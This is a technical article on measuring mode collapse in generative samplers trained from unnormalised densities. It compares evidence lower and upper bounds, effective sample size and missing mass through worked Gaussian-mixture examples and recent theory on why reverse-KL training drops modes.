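# Measuring mode collapse in generative samplers: evidence bounds, distributional distances and mode-coverage scores

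## What a generative sampler is and what it means to lose a mode

A generative sampler is a model, usually a neural network, that draws random points from a given probability distribution. It is trained using only a formula, γ(x), that gives the relative probability of any point x, whereas image and text generators learn from a collection of examples. The distribution to sample, called the target, is π(x) = γ(x)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the integral (or sum) of γ over all possible points. Evaluating γ at one point is easy, but computing Z is usually hard because it involves every point. Statisticians call log Z the log evidence.

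Generative samplers often reproduce some of the target distribution's high-probability regions, called modes, and miss others. Researchers call this mode collapse. It is easy to overlook because samples from the modes the sampler covers look right, and there are usually no true samples from the target to compare them with.

A code-breaking problem shows why γ can be easy to compute when Z is practically impossible to compute. *The Markov Chain Monte Carlo Revolution* (Diaconis, 2009) describes how a prison psychologist brought coded messages to Stanford's statistics consulting service. A student, Marc Coram, guessed that each symbol stood for one letter, digit, punctuation mark or space. He recorded how often each character follows each other character in a long English text, then scored a candidate decoding by multiplying those frequencies along the message. That product is γ. Turning it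 into a probability requires dividing by Z, the sum of the scores of all possible decodings. There are roughly 40! decodings, a number with 48 digits, and Diaconis calls the sum "unknowable practically". Coram's program repeatedly picked two symbols at random and swapped the characters assigned to them. It kept the swap if the score rose, and otherwise kept it with probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. Z cancels from that ratio, so the program never had to compute it. This is the Metropolis algorithm, the original form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), and on a scrambled passage of *Hamlet* it produced readable text after about two thousand steps.

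The standard scientific example is a molecule at a fixed temperature. The probability that its atoms are in arrangement x is proportional to e^(−βU(x)), where U is the energy and β the inverse temperature. Many molecules have several metastable states, which are shapes they keep for a long time before changing to another. *Boltzmann Generators and the New Frontier of Computational Sampling in Many-Body Systems* (Coretti, Falkner and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that draw independent configurations from different metastable states, which gives the states' relative stabilities. A sampler that misses a state gets these relative stabilities wrong.

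### Training without a dataset

A diffusion model for images and a diffusion sampler can share most of their components. However, the image model fits a dataset, while the sampler gets an energy function that it can query (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*). A dataset of cats and dogs contains dogs even if the model never generates them. The sampler has no dataset that reveals the modes of π, so it has to discover them (Jutras-Dubé, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow*). Training does use samples, but according to *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026), they come from earlier iterations of the model or from MCMC, so they can miss the same modes as the model, or miss others.

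The same shortage affects evaluation. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, observes that the quantities practitioners usually monitor are averages over the model's own draws. True samples exist for artificial targets built to have known answers, and a long conventional simulation can sometimes supply a substitute. For alanine dipeptide, a molecule of only 22 atoms, *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) takes its reference set from a 100-nanosecond simulation.

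Four families of sampler are common in this literature, and most of the seventeen methods listed in the *Beyond ELBOs* benchmark (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) belong to one of them or combine two. Variational inference takes a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians or mixtures of Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to fit the target as closely as possible. Normalizing flows pass draws from a simple distribution through an invertible network and calculate the density of each output using how much the network stretches space. Annealed Monte Carlo moves a population of points through intermediate distributions proportional to p₀(x)^(1−β) γ(x)^β, from an easily sampled distribution p₀ (β = 0) to the target (β = 1). Diffusion samplers start from noise and apply many small random steps, with a learned drift that steers the final positions towards the target.

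Mode collapse remains a problem across these designs. In *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces*, He, Blessing and colleagues (2026) describe existing samplers for discrete problems as prone to mode collapse and report that their own method substantially reduces it. For diffusion samplers, *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which collapse was severe unless the gradient of log γ was built into the network. A single poorly chosen tuning parameter can also cause collapse, as in one run in *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) that ended with 7.5% mode coverage.

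### Modes and missing mass

A mode here is a high-probability region of the target, separated from the others by very improbable territory. *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) Simulation*, a textbook chapter, uses a puzzle to show how such territory can trap a sampler. A politician tours a chain of islands, moving at most one island a day by the same rule as Coram's program, with population in place of score. Suppose there are ten islands, she starts on the first, and nobody lives on the fifth. The rule never sends her to an empty island, so she never gets past the fourth. If island number n has n thousand inhabitants, she will in the long run divide her days among islands 1 to 4 in exact proportion to their populations, but never meet the 40,000 people out of 50,000 who live on islands 6 to 10.

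To put a number on such a loss, divide the space into regions, one per mode. Let pⱼ be the mode weight, the share of the target's probability in mode j, and let qⱼ be the share of the sampler's draws that land there. Xu defines the missing mass as

M = Σⱼ max(pⱼ − qⱼ, 0).

Only modes that the sampler under-weights contribute to M. The part of M from modes the sampler never reaches (qⱼ = 0) is the support loss. The rest is weight misallocation, which comes from modes the sampler reaches too rarely. The politician has a missing mass of 0.8, all of it support loss. Since the pⱼ and the qⱼ each add up to one, the total under-weighting equals the total over-weighting, so M also equals the largest error the sampler makes in the probability of any group of modes.

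Both parts occur in practice. Xu trained diffusion-type samplers on a 16-dimensional target with 32 modes. One version entered a single mode and had a missing mass of 0.569, all support loss. Another, with a different gradient-clipping setting inside the network, reached all 32 modes and had a missing mass of 0.559, all misallocation. (Xu did not vary the setting systematically and does not claim that clipping is the general cause.)

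### Importance weights and the scores built from them

Computing M requires knowing the modes. Most of the usual scores avoid this by using the importance weight, w(x) = γ(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the density that the sampler assigns to x. For a perfect sampler, w equals Z everywhere. Weights can also correct an imperfect sampler. *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) describes how a molecular sampler built on an invertible network uses its own likelihoods to reweight its draws.

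Write E_q for an average over the sampler's draws and E_π for an average over the target's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two densities through their log ratio, and it comes in two directions:

reverse KL: KL(q‖π) = E_q(log q(x) − log π(x))

forward KL: KL(π‖q) = E_π(log π(x) − log q(x))

Neither is ever negative, and each is zero only when q = π. Because γ = Zπ, the log weight is log w = log Z + log π − log q. Averaging it over the two sets of draws gives

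ELBO = E_q(log w) = log Z − KL(q‖π)

EUBO = E_π(log w) = log Z + KL(π‖q)

These are the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and the evidence upper bound on log Z. With γ fixed, log Z is constant, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount, even if log Z is unknown.

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how even the weights are, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reverse ESS = (E_q(w))² / E_q(w²)

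forward ESS = 1 / (E_π(w) · E_π(1/w))

If q is positive wherever π is, the two formulas have the same exact value. Their estimates from finite batches can still differ greatly, because one batch comes from the sampler and the other from the target.

For example, suppose γ consists of two Gaussian peaks of standard deviation 1, ten units apart on a line, with area 7 under the left peak and 3 under the right. Then Z = 10, log Z = 2.30 in natural-log units (nats), and the mode weights are 0.7 and 0.3. One sampler reproduces the left peak and never draws from the right. Another reproduces the shape of both peaks but takes 95% of its draws from the left.

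| | Left peak only | Both peaks, 95% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.30, support loss | 0.25, weight misallocation |
| Importance weight at its draws | 7 | 7.4 on the left, 60 on the right |
| Reverse KL | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| ELBO (log Z = 2.30) | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| Reverse ESS | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Forward KL | 14.4 | 0.32 |
| EUBO | 16.7 | 2.63 |

In any ordinary batch, the left-only sampler has a perfect reverse ESS of 1.00 because its draws all carry the same weight. A Gaussian's tails extend everywhere, so a draw would eventually land near the right peak and distort the average, but only about three draws in ten million reach even the midpoint.

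### Path weights

All of these formulas require computing q(x), which is straightforward for a Gaussian or a normalizing flow. A diffusion sampler, however, reaches x by a path x₀, x₁, …, xₙ = x, and infinitely many paths end at the same x. Its density q(x) is an intractable integral over all of these paths.

The usual way round is to weigh whole paths. The probability of a path under the sampler is easy to write down: the density of the starting point, p₀(x₀), times the density F(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) of each step. To get something comparable on the target's side, one adds a backward process B(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ), which takes a point of the target and invents a history for it. The path weight is then

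w̄ = γ(xₙ) · Πₜ B(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / ( p₀(x₀) · Πₜ F(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) ).

Replacing w with w̄ gives path versions of the ELBO, EUBO and ESS. For example, *From discrete-time policies to continuous-time diffusion samplers* (2025) estimates its ELBO as the mean of log w̄ over 2,000 simulated paths. Choi and colleagues show that annealed importance sampling, the simplest form of annealed Monte Carlo, uses the same formula.

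The price is extra slack. The gap between log Z and the path ELBO is the reverse KL plus a second KL term, which measures how far the invented histories differ from the sampler's real ones. Hence

path ELBO ≤ ELBO ≤ log Z ≤ EUBO ≤ path EUBO.

A one-step example shows that the slack can appear even when the sampler is perfect. Draw x₀ from a Gaussian of variance 1 and add independent noise of variance 1, so that x₁ has variance 2, and let the target be exactly the distribution of x₁. If B models x₀ as x₁ plus noise of variance 1, the path ELBO falls ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats, below log Z. The gap can be much larger when the steps are few and large. Jutras-Dubé and colleagues give a one-dimensional, single-step example in which the true backward variance and the standard approximation differ nearly fifty-fold, and the gap is about 40 nats. They avoid the problem by replacing the random path with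 a deterministic flow, whose density can be computed without a backward process.

Xu says that the ELBO and the ESS are undefined for a diffusion-type sampler that outputs only points, which is true of the versions based on q(x). However, Blessing and colleagues use path weights to compute an ELBO for the path integral sampler, the design that Xu's sampler follows. Anyone who can record the paths and evaluate both kinds of step can therefore compute these scores, but they measure the paths, so a bad value does not necessarily mean that the samples are bad.

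### The forty-mode example

Two peaks on a line are too easy to represent the problems people care about. Blessing and colleagues include a larger case in their benchmark, an equal mixture of 40 Gaussians in 50 dimensions. Each Gaussian has variance 1 in every direction, and each coordinate of its mean is a random number between −40 and 40. Each mode has weight 1/40, or 2.5%. The mixture density is already normalised, so Z = 1 and log Z = 0. The modes are far apart relative to their width, since two means are typically about 230 units apart, while a draw is about 7 units from the mean of its own mode.

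Now consider three faulty samplers for this target.

- **Sampler A** copies one mode exactly and ignores the other 39. Its missing mass is 39/40 = 0.975, all support loss.
- **Sampler B** copies 39 modes exactly, gives each a weight of 1/39, and omits the last. Its missing mass is 1/40 = 0.025, again all support loss.
- **Sampler C** reaches all 40 modes with the correct weights, but its standard deviations are 30% too large. Its missing mass is zero.

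C has lost no mode, but it is still a poor sampler. In 50 dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian's draws lie in a thin shell around the mean. The shell's radius is about 7 for the target and about 9 for C, and draws typically vary from these radii by less than one unit. Most of C's draws therefore fall where the target's rarely do. A measure of mode collapse should rank A as much the worst of the three, detect B's small loss, and not count C's excess width as a missing mode.

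### What each measure requires

Several measures do not involve densities. The Sinkhorn distance measures the least movement needed to turn one set of samples into another, with an entropy term that speeds up the calculation. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this distance so that it is zero between a distribution and itself. Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between two sets of samples. Entropic mode coverage (EMC) measures how evenly the sampler's draws spread over a list of known modes. Where log Z is known, one can also compare it with the sampler's estimate, the logarithm of its mean importance weight.

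| Measure | Density q(x) or path weight | Samples from the target | Mode locations | Value of log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | yes | no | no | only to convert it into a KL |
| Reverse ESS | yes | no | no | no |
| Error in estimated log Z | yes | no | no | yes |
| EUBO | yes | yes | no | only to convert it into a KL |
| Forward ESS | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sinkhorn distance and divergence | no | yes | no | no |
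| MMD | no | yes | no | no |
| EMC | no | no | yes | no |
| Missing mass | no | no | yes, with mode weights | no |

The information available for evaluating a sampler depends on the target. Blessing and colleagues' benchmark has twelve kinds of target. The five synthetic ones come with log Z and true samples, and four of them also have identifiable modes. The other seven, which include regressions on credit and cancer data and a model of where pine saplings grow in Finland, come with none of the three. Blessing and colleagues compare samplers on these seven by the ELBO.

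## Why the evidence lower bound barely registers a lost mode

For many real targets, the ELBO is the only score we can compute, so it matters how much this score drops when a sampler loses a mode. The drop is small and easy to calculate.

Let S be a region that contains some of the target's modes, and let π(S) be the share of the target's probability inside it. Suppose a sampler reproduces the target perfectly within S and never leaves it. Its density is π(x)/π(S) inside S and zero outside. Since γ = Zπ, every draw has the same importance weight,

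w(x) = γ(x)/q(x) = Z · π(S),

and the average of its logarithm is

ELBO = log Z + log π(S).

Losing half of the target's mass therefore lowers the evidence lower bound by log 2, or 0.69 nats. Losing 90% lowers it by 2.30 nats, and losing 99% lowers it by 4.61.

Whether 2.30 nats is a lot depends on what else lowers the ELBO. For separated modes, the reverse KL splits into two sums:

KL(q‖π) = Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ) + Σⱼ qⱼ KLⱼ

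Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the target's and the sampler's weights for mode j, and KLⱼ is the reverse KL between their shapes within that mode. The sum over weights cannot exceed log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest pⱼ, so for K equally weighted modes the worst possible collapse raises it to log K. The sum over shapes is unbounded and tends to grow with the dimension, because small errors in each coordinate add up.

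### The forty-mode example

Sampler A copies one of the 40 modes, so its ELBO is −log 40 = −3.69. Sampler B copies 39 of them and scores log(39/40) = −0.025. Sampler C covers all 40 with the right weights, but its standard deviations are too large by a factor s = 1.3. For a Gaussian in d dimensions that error costs

(d/2) · (s² − 1 − log s²),

which is 0.083 nats per coordinate and 4.13 nats in 50 dimensions.

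| | A: one mode | B: 39 modes | C: all modes, too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0 |
| ELBO (log Z = 0) | −3.69 | −0.025 | −4.13 |
| Reverse ESS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Mean importance weight (Z = 1) | 0.025 | 0.975 | 1 |

So the ELBO ranks the sampler that lost 39 modes above the one that lost none. This ranking depends on the dimension, which has nothing to do with mode collapse. A's score is −3.69 in any dimension, while C's falls steadily as the dimension grows and drops below A's at 45 dimensions. B's lost mode lowers its score about as much as making every mode 2.3% too wide, an error few people would worry about.

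The ELBO is right about C, which is further from the target in reverse KL, but people mistakenly read it as a measure of coverage. Blessing and colleagues illustrate this with a sampler that at first spreads over the whole target, including the empty regions between modes, and so has an ELBO far below log Z. Once the sampler concentrates on high-density regions, its ELBO is close to log Z, whether or not it still covers all the modes. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* also warns that a high ELBO does not imply that a sampler has captured every important mode.

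### Effective sample size

The reverse ESS is worse, because it depends only on how even the weights are. Xu proves that if q equals the target restricted to S, the reverse ESS is exactly 1 for every batch size, however small π(S) is. This is because every weight equals Zπ(S), a constant that cancels from (E_q(w))²/E_q(w²).

The reverse ESS stays high even when q only approximately copies the target inside S. If the log ratio of q(x) to π(x)/π(S) always lies between −δ and δ inside S, every weight is between e^(−δ) and e^δ times Zπ(S). The squared mean is then at least e^(−2δ) times (Zπ(S))², and the mean square is at most e^(2δ) times the same quantity, so π(S) cancels again and the reverse ESS is at least e^(−4δ). With δ = 0.05, the reverse ESS is at least about 0.82 whether the sampler covers the whole target or a thousandth of it.

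Xu's numerical example uses a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions as the target and one of its components as the sampler. The ESS is about 0.99 even though the sampler misses 87% of the mass. Xu found similar results with normalizing flows trained on the reverse KL. These flows reached two of eight modes and missed 78–87% of the mass, but their ESS was between 0.91 and 0.97.

The forty-mode table gives the reverse ESS that a real batch would produce. Sampler A's exact reverse ESS is close to 0 because of its Gaussian tails, but the draws responsible are too rare to ever be seen in practice. Including the tails hardly changes the ELBO, because the ELBO averages the logarithm of the weight.

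### Comparing normalising constants

The mean weight E_q(w) is the usual estimate of Z. For a sampler confined to S, q cancels from the average and leaves the integral of γ over S. Xu writes the result as

E_q(w) = Z · π(S) = Z · (1 − support loss).

Anyone who knows Z from another source can therefore calculate the support loss exactly. Sampler A's mean weight of 0.025 gives a support loss of 0.975.

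The same cancellation makes the comparison useless for weight misallocation. If q is positive wherever π is, then E_q(w) = Z, however badly the sampler divides its draws among the modes. More computation does not help, because the quantity being estimated does not depend on the misallocation. The missing mass that can hide in this way approaches 1 − p_min, when nearly all the draws come from the lightest mode. (Xu gives a smaller figure, one minus the weight of the heaviest mode, which is the case where the draws pile up there instead.)

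The two-peak target on a line shows all three scores at once. Its peaks have areas 7 and 3, so Z = 10 and log Z = 2.30. Suppose a sampler always gets the shape of each peak right, but takes fewer and fewer of its draws from the right one:

| Share of draws from the right peak | Missing mass | ELBO | Mean weight | Reverse ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 0 | 2.30 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 2.10 | 10 | 0.43 |
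| 1% | 0.29 | 1.99 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.299 | 1.95 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.95 | 7 | 1.00 |

The reverse ESS responds strongly to misallocation. It falls to 0.01 as the right peak fades, then jumps back to a perfect score when the peak disappears. When estimated from a finite batch, it can jump back earlier. If the right peak's share is 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing none from that peak. Such a batch gives an ESS of 1.00 and an estimate of about 7 for Z.

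Support loss is also harder to repair. Importance weights can correct the sampler with a 5% share by giving its rare draws from the right peak more weight, but they cannot correct the sampler that never draws from that peak. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* (2025) notes that reverse-KL training in general can ignore modes with less mass, and that neither importance sampling nor MCMC built on the trained network can then remove the bias.

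### Averaging more weights before taking the logarithm

*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) introduced a tighter lower bound on log Z, which averages k weights before taking the logarithm:

L_k = E_q( log( (w₁ + … + w_k)/k ) )

With k = 1, L_k is the ELBO, and increasing k never moves it further from log Z. But increasing k does not expose a lost mode if every weight equals Zπ(S), because every average of k weights then also equals Zπ(S), and L_k = log Z + log π(S) for all k. Sampler A therefore scores −3.69 for every k.

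*Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference with Mixtures* (2020) shows that L_k converges to log Z if the importance weights are bounded. A lost mode breaks this condition because the weight γ/q is infinite or enormous there. L_k would still converge to log Z eventually for a Gaussian sampler, since its tails extend over the lost mode. On the two-peak target, however, a sampler that covers only the left peak would need draws at least eight standard deviations from its centre to make up most of the missing area, and only about one draw in 10¹⁵ lands that far out.

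A larger k puts A and C in a better order. C's low ELBO comes from uneven weights, and averaging evens them out. With k = 2, C's score is already about −2.7, above A's, and it approaches zero as k grows. But B still looks almost perfect at −0.025. Since L_k converges to the logarithm of the mean weight, a large k also removes the ELBO's small penalty for misallocation. The score of the sampler that takes 5% of its draws from the right peak rises from 2.10 to the ideal 2.30.

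Using L_k as the training objective can change which sampler one ends up with. *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* (2026) argues that maximising the importance-weighted bound penalises samplers whose tails are too light, and so encourages q to spread over both modes of a two-mode target. *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference with Mixtures* predicts the same benefit for mixture models, and proposes a version that draws from every component and weights the draws by the mixture weights. This benefit in training would not make L_k a better test of a sampler that has already lost a mode.

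### What the bound guarantees when log Z is known

Suppose someone has worked out log Z independently, and let g be the gap log Z − ELBO. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so for any sampler confined to S,

ELBO ≤ log E_q(w) = log Z + log π(S),

and therefore

π(S) ≥ e^(−g).

This needs no assumption about how well the sampler fits the target inside S. If the gap is 0.1 nats, the sampler's support holds at least 90% of the target's mass, and if it is 0.01 nats, at least 99%. The guarantee also holds for the path ELBO, but it is weaker because the path ELBO is lower, which makes its gap larger.

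A small gap guarantees that the sampler covers most of the target's probability mass, but a large gap could mean either lost modes or merely poor shapes. The guaranteed minimum coverage equals the true coverage for A (2.5%) and B (97.5%), but for C it is only 1.6%, when the true coverage is 100%.

A guarantee about support also leaves out modes that the sampler reaches too rarely, and it is empty for a sampler with Gaussian tails, whose support is formally the whole space. Pinsker's inequality covers these cases. It says that two distributions cannot disagree about the probability of any region by more than √(KL/2), and the missing mass M is a disagreement of this kind, so

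M ≤ √(g/2).

A gap of 0.02 nats limits the missing mass to 0.1. Once the gap reaches 2 nats, the inequality says nothing.

Samples can still be wrong in some respects even when the gap tends to zero. The probability of a small ball around a fixed point shrinks as some power of the ball's radius. *Beyond Global Divergences* (2026) proves that a sequence of approximations can all have the wrong power at that point while their reverse KL tends to zero. This is an error in fine local detail rather than a lost mode.

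The more practical worry is the source of the reference value for log Z. If that value is too low, g is too small and the guarantee is stronger than it should be. Xu reports that a weak version of annealed importance sampling was off by 4.1 nats on log Z and never detected any missing mass. An underestimate of that size could hide the loss of 98% of the target.

When log Z is unknown, we can't calculate the gap between it and the ELBO, so we can only rank samplers by their ELBOs. A difference of one nat between two samplers could come from a lost mode, slightly wrong widths, or both. The EUBO would help separate these possibilities, but it requires target samples.

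### Why training on the bound loses modes

A flexible enough model that fully minimised the reverse KL would not collapse, because the reverse KL is zero only when q = π. Collapse can still happen because training only weakly favours finding a missing region. If a sampler already fits S perfectly, finding the rest lowers the reverse KL by at most −log π(S) nats. Training also estimates the gradient from the sampler's own draws, which carry no information about regions they never reach.

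According to recent theory, mode collapse can occur because the model family cannot represent several modes at once, so even its best member is collapsed. Training can also fail to reach the exact target when the family contains it.

Mean-field inference is a clear case of an inadequate family. It uses distributions in which all coordinates are independent. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, study a target made of two components, P₀ with weight w and P₁ with weight 1 − w. They assume that at least two coordinates separate the components, so that P₀ is low in both and P₁ is high in both. If a mean-field sampler visited both components, then independence would force it to produce some points that are low in one coordinate and high in the other. The target has no mass there, and the reverse KL would be infinite. The sampler therefore has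 to choose. If it chooses P₀, its reverse KL is

KL(q‖P₀) − log w,

and −log w is just the log π(S) penalty again.

If the coordinates are independent within each component, the best sampler draws only from P₀ when w is 0.51 and only from P₁ when w is 0.49.

Real components overlap a little, and Sheng and colleagues extend the result to allow for it. Let ε be the largest share of either component that lies outside its own corner, and let b be log 2 plus the smallest reverse KL that any mean-field sampler can achieve. If ε ≤ e^(−2b), then every optimal sampler gives one of the two corners at most

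(1 − t − √(1 − 2t))/2, where t = b/log(1/ε).

For two equally weighted Gaussians of variance 1 in the plane, centred at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), ε is about 0.0027 and b is at most 2 log 2. An optimal mean-field sampler therefore puts no more than 1.8% of its draws in the corner it samples less, where the target has about half its mass. A better optimiser cannot help, because the result is about the optimum itself. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the two Gaussians differ in only one coordinate, so a mean-field distribution can represent the mixture exactly. Sheng and colleagues propose learning such a rotation along with the sampler, but leave a general remedy for more than two components to future work.

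Normalizing flows and mixtures do not have this limitation. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) study a target made of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred on opposite sides of the origin at distance R from it. They fit it with a mixture of two Gaussians that could match it exactly. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and keep the model's means at distance R from the origin to simplify the mathematics.

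Suppose first that the model has the correct weights and trains only its means. Below a critical separation, the means end up on different target modes. Above it, a stable collapsed solution appears, in which both means point towards the same mode. The reverse KL pushes the model's two components apart, but this force comes from their overlap and becomes exponentially weak as R grows. Each mean then follows the target's pull almost independently of the other. In moderate dimensions, restarting from another random seed may avoid the collapse.

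If the weights are also trainable, both means first move towards the same target mode. Once one of them reaches it, the other component's weight shrinks. The pull on a component's mean is proportional to its weight, so the shrinking component almost stops moving. At smaller separations it eventually recovers, but Soletskyi and colleagues estimate that the time this takes grows like e^(R²), a factor about 1,100 times larger at R = 4 than at R = 3. During this time, the ELBO would appear to have converged.

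Normalizing flows showed the same pattern. On a two-dimensional target with weights of one third and two thirds, a flow found both modes at R = 2.5 but collapsed at R = 3.1. The critical separation also fell as the dimension increased.

Starting with a sampler wide enough to cover every mode does not always prevent collapse. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, tried this on a similar target in 512 dimensions, with R = 3 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The model's two components had equal fixed weights, but this time their variances were trainable. The variances quickly shrank to 1, and both means moved to the heavier mode.

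The theory explains why. Write m for the alignment of a model mean with the heavier mode, from −1 (on the lighter mode) to 1 (on the heavier one). When the modes are far apart relative to the model's width, a mean goes to the lighter mode only if m is below −a, where

a = log(0.8/0.2)/(2R²) = 0.077.

In 512 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has an alignment of 0.044, positive or negative. By this rule, each mean has about a 4% chance of moving toward the lighter mode.

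Annealing did work. Fogliani and colleagues first train on a flattened target proportional to π^β, with β well below 1, and then raise β to 1 exponentially over a time t₀. While β is below roughly 1/R², the model's components overlap enough to repel each other, and the means move off in opposite directions. In the limit of high dimension, the collapse probability comes out as

erf(a · √d · e^(−I)),

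where erf is the error function and I measures how much the means separate during the hot phase. For a start at β = 1/90 and t₀ = 25, one of the schedules they ran, the formula gives a collapse probability of about 17%. Doubling t₀ brings it down to about 1%. Starting hotter without allowing more time can backfire, because β then rises too quickly. Experiments with flows in 128 dimensions, on targets with two and with five modes, showed the same trade-off.

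In both of these studies, the unequal weights could explain the collapse, since a heavier mode has a stronger influence on the sampler. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) removes that explanation by using equal weights. Its sampler is a linear flow, which moves each point x according to dx/dt = Wx for a trainable matrix W. The flow starts from a mixture of m equally weighted Gaussians and must carry them to m equally weighted target modes, in directions at right angles to the starting ones. A rotation does this perfectly, so the flow always has a correct solution available.

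Even so, some random initialisations led to a W that sends two starting modes to the same target mode and leaves another target mode empty. Brandon and colleagues calculate that the gradient at such a solution is zero for well-separated modes, and in their simulations training settles there. W squeezes the starting mixture along the line joining the two starting modes until the mixture's spread in that direction matches the width of one target mode. By the formula for mode weights, this mistake lowers the evidence lower bound by (2/m) · log 2 nats, plus any loss from errors of shape. With ten modes, the mode-weight term is 0.14 nats, although the sampler misses a tenth of the target.

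A comparison with another training objective suggests that the reverse KL causes the collapse. Brandon and colleagues also trained linear flows by flow matching, which fits the model to the correct velocities along paths that end in target samples. These models did not collapse when the modes had equal weights, even as the number of modes grew. When the weights were unequal, the models learned the light modes late, so a run that stops early can still miss some. But flow matching in this form requires samples from the target, which a generative sampler doesn't have.

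These results all concern well-separated mixtures and fairly simple models, and none covers diffusion samplers. Fogliani and colleagues suggest that training on whole paths may be more robust to collapse, but have not tested this. Such training can still collapse, since one of Xu's diffusion-type samplers entered only one of 32 modes.

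## Evidence upper bounds and other ratios computed on target samples

The EUBO averages the log importance weight over samples from the target, so it takes in regions that the sampler never enters. It equals log Z plus the forward KL, and it splits into two terms:

EUBO = E_π(log γ) − E_π(log q).

The term E_π(log γ) is the same for every sampler, so two samplers' EUBOs on the same target differ only in −E_π(log q), the average of −log q(x) over the target samples.

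This average is what makes a lost mode expensive. For a Gaussian sampler with variance 1 and mean μ in d dimensions,

−log q(x) = (d/2) · log 2π + ‖x − μ‖²/2.

A target sample from a lost mode at distance D from the nearest covered mode contributes about D²/2 nats more to the EUBO than a sample from the covered mode. If q closely matches π on the modes it covers, losing the others adds at most log(1/p_min) to the reverse KL, but the forward KL has no such limit. If q is zero anywhere that π has mass, the EUBO is infinite.

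### The forty-mode example

The squared distance between two means averages about 53,300, so a target sample from any of the 39 modes that sampler A lacks adds about 26,700 nats. A's EUBO is then about 26,000. (The exact figure depends on the random means.)

The mode that sampler B misses is typically about 190 units from its nearest neighbour. A target sample there adds about 18,000 nats, but only one target sample in 40 falls there, so B's EUBO is about 450 nats.

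Sampler C's excess width (s = 1.3) costs

(d/2) · (log s² + 1/s² − 1) = 2.9 nats.

| | A: one mode | B: 39 modes | C: all modes, too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0 |
| ELBO (log Z = 0) | −3.69 | −0.025 | −4.13 |
| EUBO | about 26,000 | about 450 | 2.9 |
| EUBO − ELBO | about 26,000 | about 450 | 7.0 |

The ELBO ranks B first, A second and C last. The EUBO ranks C first, B second and A last, which matches the order of their missing mass. Adding dimensions doesn't change the EUBO order of A and C, since each extra dimension adds about 520 nats to A's EUBO and 0.06 to C's.

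The same contrast appears in the diffusion samplers that Choi and colleagues trained on a five-dimensional version of this target. One had an ELBO of −5.19 and an EUBO of about 3,160, while another had a worse ELBO, −11.46, but an EUBO of only 2.3. A Gaussian copy of a single mode would have an EUBO of about 2,600 in five dimensions, so the first sampler's value is consistent with severe collapse.

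### Distance counts as well as mass

Jutras-Dubé and colleagues read a smaller EUBO as better mode coverage. This holds in the forty-mode example but not in general, because the penalty for a lost mode is roughly its weight times D²/2, where D is its distance in standard deviations. Losing 30% of the target at a distance of 10 standard deviations adds about 15 nats to the EUBO, and so does losing 0.3% at a distance of 100.

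Errors in shape also add up with dimension, as they do in the ELBO. In 100 dimensions, C's excess width raises the upper bound by 5.8 nats. A sampler that drops one of two equal modes five standard deviations apart misses half the target's mass, which raises the bound by about 5.6 nats.

The two-peak target on a line, for which log Z = 2.30, shows what happens as a mode fades:

| Share of draws from the right peak | Missing mass | ELBO | EUBO |
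|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 2.10 | 2.63 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 1.99 | 3.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.299 | 1.95 | 3.76 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.95 | 16.7 |

Unlike the reverse ESS, the EUBO never returns to a good score when the peak disappears, but it measures the amount of missing mass poorly. Each tenfold cut in the right peak's share adds only about 0.7 nats, while removing the last 0.1% adds 13, although the missing mass hardly changes. Placing the peaks 20 units apart instead of 10 would raise the last entry to about 62 and leave the others unchanged.

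A sampler can also have a moderate EUBO without reproducing any mode. In the forty-mode example, a Gaussian centred on the origin with a standard deviation of 40 has an EUBO of 164, although almost none of its draws land in a mode. If 1% of sampler A's draws came from this Gaussian, A's EUBO would fall from 26,000 to about 164, even though 99% of its draws would still come from one mode.

Blessing and colleagues report an EUBO of 164.1 and an ELBO of −3.69 for a single Gaussian trained on this target. A Gaussian that copies one mode would have that ELBO, but its EUBO would be near 26,000. They record the best value of each score during training, so the EUBO probably comes from a wide starting distribution and the ELBO from the collapsed one.

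### Reading the gap without knowing Z

Subtracting one bound from the other removes log Z:

EUBO − ELBO = KL(π‖q) + KL(q‖π).

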